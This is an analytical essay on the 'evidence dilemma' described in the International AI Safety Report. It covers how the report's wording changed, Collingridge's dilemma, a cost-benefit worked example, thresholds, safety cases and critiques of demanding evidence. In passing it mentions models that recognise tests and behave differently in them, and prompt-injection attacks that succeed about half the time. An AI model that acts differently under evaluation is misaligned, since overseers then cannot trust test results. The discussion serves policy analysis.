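The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of deciding what to do about AI when evidence is limited. Policymakers can act early and risk wasting money on an unnecessary or ineffective measure, or wait for strong evidence and risk getting it too late. Including a success rate, a date and a confidence level with each statement about AI would make the statements easier to check, but governments would still have to decide what to do when confidence was low.

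### The argument in the 2025 Report

Bengio sets out the dilemma in the key findings, the executive summary and the chapter on risk management. His argument has four premises:

1. AI capabilities sometimes advance in sudden and unexpected leaps.
2. Some risks therefore emerge faster than researchers can gather evidence about them.
3. If policymakers act on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective.
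4. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and it may even be too late to reduce the risk.

He concludes that policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of coming advances without much scientific evidence. He does not judge which mistake would be worse, in keeping with the rule that no edition recommends policies.

The o3 results, which surprised Bengio, support the first premise. But researchers still disagree about how suddenly new abilities appear, and the length of the software tasks that agents can complete has grown along a fairly steady curve. The argument holds even if progress is steady. If an ability doubles every four months, roughly the recent rate for task length, it will grow 64-fold in the two years a law might take to draft and pass. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it will still grow about 11-fold. In the 2026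 Report, Bengio and colleagues make this simpler point, that the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years.

For the second premise, the 2025 executive summary gives the example of students cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread in schools and universities within a year. This shows how fast a risk can emerge, but it is a poor example of a leap in capability, because language models could write a passable essay before ChatGPT. The sudden change was that any student could use one for free, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A government that watched only benchmark scores would have had little warning, because the useful signs were prices and user numbers.

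Bengio concludes that the faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage after the fact and the more valuable preparation becomes. He adds that while the evidence is incomplete, decision-makers cannot be sure whether a risk will emerge or has already emerged.

The third premise has the least support. The passages on the dilemma give an example of a risk that emerged quickly, but none of a measure that was introduced too early. The 2026 Report has a possible example elsewhere. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues write that such thresholds may become less effective because they do not count the extra computation used in inference scaling.

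The fourth premise is strongest where nobody can undo the damage. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy and the developer can't recall it. The Second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), describes attempts to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but recent research found that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning. A government that waits until a published model proves dangerous therefore has few options left. Waiting is less risky if a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw it.

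### How the wording changed

The Interim Report approached the same problem through the precautionary principle. The best-known version of this principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Bengio wrote that, under this principle, the likely impact of AI and the possible speed of progress made it urgent to build consensus and put resources into understanding and addressing the risks.

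That is a mild request, but the principle is not neutral because it covers only the mistake of waiting too long. The later editions also describe the mistake of acting too early.

| Passage | Danger of acting early | Danger of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, key findings | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Society is unprepared, or can no longer reduce the risk |
| 2025, executive summary | Measures may be unnecessary | Society is vulnerable to risks that emerge rapidly |
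| 2026, executive summary | "Entrenching ineffective interventions" | Society is vulnerable to potentially serious harm |
| 2026, introduction and risk management chapter | Measures may be ineffective or even harmful | Society is vulnerable to various risks |

The 2026 Report gives more weight to the downsides of acting early. An unnecessary measure may waste money only once, but it will keep wasting money if it becomes entrenched because officials have built a department around it and companies have paid to comply. It can also make people think that someone has dealt with the problem. A harmful measure leaves people worse off than no measure would, for example by driving users from a well-monitored product to an unmonitored one. The 2026 passages also no longer mention that waiting could make a risk impossible to reduce.

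The 2025 report attributed the dilemma to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress. The 2026 report attributes it to gaps in scientific understanding and to companies not sharing much of what they know about their own systems. Outsiders can't easily learn this themselves by repeating the work, because the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

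This is a better account because governments can act on part of the problem. They can require a company to disclose a test result it already has, even though they can't order scientists to understand neural networks by a deadline.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The idea is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission in the early days of motoring, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

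In Collingridge's dilemma, people know too little about a technology early on and have too little power to change it later. The evidence dilemma has the same structure, with two differences. First, cars took decades to become entrenched, while ChatGPT reached 100 million people in two months, so the period in which change is easy may be very short. Second, Collingridge worried mainly that the technology would become hard to change, and the 2026 Report adds that policy can too, so a government can get stuck whether it acts early or late.

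Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions that they could easily correct once they learned more. For AI, a reporting rule that expires after two years unless legislators renew it would fit this advice better than a permanent licensing system. The advice works less well for a decision such as publishing a model's weights, which nobody can reverse.

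### A worked example

A simple model shows what the choice between acting and waiting depends on. The model and its numbers are an illustration and do not come from any edition of the International AI Safety Report. It uses five quantities:

- *C* is the cost of the measure.
- *H* is the harm if the risk is real and nobody acts.
- *p* is the probability that the risk is real.
- *e* is the share of the harm that the measure averts.
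- *q* is the probability that, if the risk is real, clear evidence arrives in time to act on it.

A government that acts now always pays for the measure, and still suffers the remaining harm if the risk is real:

cost of acting now = *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*

A government that waits pays nothing if the risk is not real. If it is real, the government either gets the evidence in time and takes the measure then, or gets it too late and suffers the full harm:

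cost of waiting = *p*[*q*(*C* + (1 − *e*)*H*) + (1 − *q*)*H*]

Acting now is better when its cost is lower, which simplifies to:

*C*(1 − *pq*) < *p*(1 − *q*)*eH*

The left side is the extra money the government can expect to spend by acting now, and the right side is the extra harm it can expect to prevent.

Suppose the measure costs $20 billion, the risk has a 10% chance of being real, the harm would be $1,000 billion if it is, and the measure would prevent half of that harm. Acting now then costs $70 billion on average, whatever the value of *q*.

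| Chance that evidence arrives in time (*q*) | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 billion | Act now |
| 50% | $76 billion | Act now |
| 62.5% | $70 billion | Equal |
| 90% | $56.8 billion | Wait |
| 100% | $52 billion | Wait |

Two ministers could agree on the size of the danger, its probability and the burden of the measure, and still disagree about whether to act, because only one trusts the tests to give enough warning. The probability that evidence arrives in time, *q*, is lower if a model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them. It is also lower if the legislature is slow, because the evidence must arrive early enough to act on.

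The result also depends on how an early measure fails. If the measure averts only 20% of the harm, acting now costs $100 billion, as much as never acting, and waiting is better even when *q* is 50%. If the measure works as planned but becomes entrenched, and costs $40 billion when the risk turns out not to be real, acting now costs $88 billion. Waiting is then better for any *q* above 25%.

The model leaves out false alarms, in which evidence seems to show a danger that doesn't exist, so the table understates the losses from waiting. It also assumes that the government would take the same measure later as now. A government that has learned more could probably design a better one, which would make the losses from waiting smaller than the table suggests.

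### Early warning

Bengio sees a partial solution to this dilemma in the early warning systems and risk management frameworks that companies and governments have begun to build. An early warning system aims to detect a dangerous ability while it is still weak. In the worked example, such a system raises *q*.

The system has to leave a margin below the dangerous level because abilities grow between tests. If an ability doubles every four months and a company tests for it every six months, it can grow about 2.8-fold between tests. The company should therefore raise the alarm when a model reaches about a third of the dangerous level. The margin should be larger if users are likely to find ways to get more out of a model after its release. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies differ in how often they test and how much margin they leave.

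Forecasts can also serve as a warning, but their recent record is poor. A government that relied on the experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030 would have been more than three years late.

### Measures triggered by thresholds

Another approach is to agree on the response before the evidence is available. Under an "if-then commitment", as the report calls it, a developer names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and takes the agreed measures if the model has it. In an example from the 2025 edition, one company promised several layers of protection against misuse once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use weapons of mass destruction.

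This postpones most of the burden until there is some reason to accept it. It also saves time, because people have already debated the response and can carry it out as soon as the test result comes in. How well it works depends largely on what the threshold measures.

| Threshold | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Easy to measure, and known long before any harm | An unreliable guide to risk |
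| Capability | Testers can observe it and to some extent measure it | Covers only part of what makes a model risky |
| Estimated risk | Concerns the harm itself | Methods for estimating the risk of AI are immature |

According to the Interim Report, some nuclear regulators set a risk threshold, requiring operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. The report also states that methods for estimating the risk of general-purpose AI are too new for good quantitative analysis, so developers have mostly used capability thresholds.

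A capability threshold has the same problems as the measurements it relies on. Suppose a law imposed extra duties on a developer once its AI agent could complete software tasks that take a person eight hours. The law would need to state a success rate. METR's 50% time horizons are about five times as long as its 80% ones, so if horizons double every four months, choosing 80% rather than 50% would delay the duties by about nine months. Even with a stated rate, it could be unclear whether an agent had crossed the threshold. METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the developer could argue that its agent had not reached eight hours, and the regulator could argue that it had.

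In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies with a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which sets out how a company will test and control its most capable models. The number had more than doubled within the year. Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and AI that acts autonomously. They usually combine tests, capability thresholds, protection against model theft, and possible responses, from restricting access to pausing development.

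The Second Key Update identifies two main weaknesses. Many of the measures are voluntary, and one study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, which is worrying because anyone who steals the weights can bypass most of the other protections. The frameworks often fail to connect a capability to the real-world harm it could cause. A company may say it will restrict access at a certain point without explaining why it chose that point or how much risk it considers acceptable.

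A threshold agreed in advance is still better than none, because outsiders can compare the company's actions with its promise. But a company that can revise its own promise can change the threshold as its models approach it.

### Evidence of safety before release

Some frameworks require the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Developers usually do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and military software already have to produce them. The developer identifies what could go wrong, works out how it might happen, and assesses the protections against it. A regulator or another qualified body then judges the argument.

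Safety cases differ from thresholds in practice when the evidence is unclear. A threshold rule lets the developer release the model unless tests show that it is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires evidence that it is safe enough before release. Bengio notes in the Interim Report that safety cases work whether progress is slow or fast, because it is easy to show that a weak model is safe enough and a strong one requires more proof. This means that nobody has to predict when strong models will arrive.

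But safety is much harder to prove for AI than for aircraft. Failing to find an ability doesn't establish that a model lacks it, and Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A regulator that demanded such assurances for a leading model would in effect ban it. If the regulator accepted less, it would have to rely on its own judgement, and few regulators have enough technical staff to judge well. Safety cases can also leave out important dangers, so the Interim Report mentions that outside experts could write a "risk case" that argues the opposite.

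Few developers use safety cases consistently. The Second Key Update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their risk management. Most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls worked in practice.

### What three companies did in 2025

Biology provides the clearest case of companies acting on inconclusive evidence. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. None of the companies had shown that the models would be of real help, but all three released them with extra protection, including stronger security, limits on use and real-time monitoring.

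The companies combined the two approaches by treating an unclear result as a reason to take precautions but not to hold back the product. A strict threshold rule would not have required any protection, because nobody had shown that a model had crossed the threshold. Requiring a strict safety case might have blocked the release.

The precautions made sense by the reasoning in the worked example, because the possible harm was enormous and the measures were cheap compared with cancelling a product. But the case is less encouraging as a model for governments. The companies ran the tests, interpreted the results and chose the response, and Bengio and colleagues cite the companies' own documents for all of it. The safeguards also had known weaknesses. By the developers' own figures, attackers who hid instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

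Nobody can tell whether the precautions prevented anything. If no attack happens, the reason may be that the safeguards worked, that the models were never dangerous, or that nobody tried. This makes it hard to learn from successful precautions.

### Demands for evidence as a way to delay

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, criticise calls to hold AI regulation to a high standard of evidence. They accept that policymaking needs evidence, but argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They also point out that industries used such calls to delay regulation and protect their interests in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. Casper was in the writing group for both full editions of the International AI Safety Report.

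The two historical cases differ in how strong the evidence was at the time. By 1965 the evidence against tobacco was already strong. The US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry was disputing a known danger. In 1985 scientists had good theoretical reasons to expect global warming, but they had not yet clearly detected a human influence in the temperature record. The position of someone worried about future AI is much closer to the second case, in which waiting turned out to be harmful.

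A defender of high standards of evidence could reply that these examples are one-sided, because people remember the warnings that came true. At least one warning about AI did not come true. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence that the smaller versions had been misused. The precaution was probably unnecessary, but it had few downsides and was easy to reverse.

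A company may demand proof because it wants to avoid regulation and still be right that the proof is missing. The stronger part of the objection is about who holds the evidence. If the companies that would pay for a measure also control most of the tests that could justify it, they have little reason to hurry. In the worked example, the people who would bear the cost *C* could keep *q* low.

### Policy that produces evidence

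Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They list 15 goals for such regulation and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do much more. Rishi Bommasani, Ho, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) discussed the evidence dilemma in *Science* and asked how policy could help produce evidence faster. Several of them, including Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, had been Senior Advisers to the 2025 Report.

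Raising the chance of timely evidence (*q*) is the most useful response to the dilemma, because it gives governments an option besides acting now or waiting. In the worked example, raising *q* from 50% to 90% cuts the cost of the best available choice from $70 billion to $56.8 billion. A testing and reporting programme that achieved this would be worth up to $13.2 billion, even if it never prevented any harm directly. The increase must be large enough to change the decision. Raising *q* from 50% to 60% would be worth nothing, because acting now would still be the better choice.

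Rules of this kind are usually easy to correct, which Collingridge recommended, but they don't remove the dilemma. A government has to pass a reporting rule before it knows what the reports will contain, and critics can call that premature too. Disclosure also can't provide evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as how a future model will behave, and the only conclusive evidence of the worst harms would be the harms themselves.

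Bengio and colleagues report that governments, including those of China, the EU and the United States, have called for evidence to be produced faster and begun to act on that call, with measures that include safety evaluations, public disclosures, whistleblower protections and incident reports. For example, the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act require developers to share information about risks in some cases. Most of these measures were too new for the 2026 Report to assess whether they work.

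Researchers use the phrase "evidence dilemma" more than politicians do. In a foreword to the 2026 Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes the same problem without using the phrase, noting "significant evidence gaps" that he writes must be addressed alongside innovation. The UK Department for Education's *Evidence-informed policymaking and fast-changing technology* (2026) proposes principles for making policy with evidence when technology changes quickly, using AI in education as its example. Bengio's example of a risk that grew within a year also came from schools.

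### Does the framing favour early action?

Another objection is to the term "evidence dilemma" itself. If the evidence for a measure were good enough, there would be no dilemma, so anyone who uses the term concedes that it isn't. On this view, governments should never act on insufficient evidence, and the term makes doing so respectable.

The weakness of this objection is that it treats "sufficient" as a fixed standard. People insure their houses without any evidence that they are about to burn down, because the premium is small and the loss would be large. The same reasoning applies to policy. If the government in the worked example had to choose between acting now and never acting, the measure would be worth taking whenever

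*p* > *C* ÷ (*eH*)

With the same numbers, the measure is justified if the risk has at least a 4% chance of being real. If the measure cost ten times as much, that threshold would be 40%. Evidence too weak to justify an expensive measure can therefore still justify a cheap one.

But an argument based on this formula can go wrong. If someone claims that the harm would be a thousand times larger, the required probability falls to 0.004%, and no research could show that a new technology is safer than that. Advocates who can make the imagined harm as large as they like can justify almost any measure. The protection against this is to ask for evidence about the other quantities, especially whether the measure would work, which people can often test even when the harm is speculative.

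A fairer complaint is that the report understates the downsides of acting. Its scope covers AI's risks but not its benefits, so readers learn much more about what could happen if governments wait than about what people would lose if a rule delayed a useful medical tool. In 2024, Ciarán Seoighe similarly objected that the tone was too negative. The 2026 Report partly addresses this complaint by warning of entrenched and harmful measures. It also describes the downsides of international coordination, which can limit national sovereignty, reduce experiments with different rules and take years to negotiate.

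Even so, a policymaker using the worked example will find far more in the report about *H* than about *C*. Bengio acknowledges in the 2025 edition that good policy has to consider benefits as well as risks, so a government needs a second source of evidence before it can decide.
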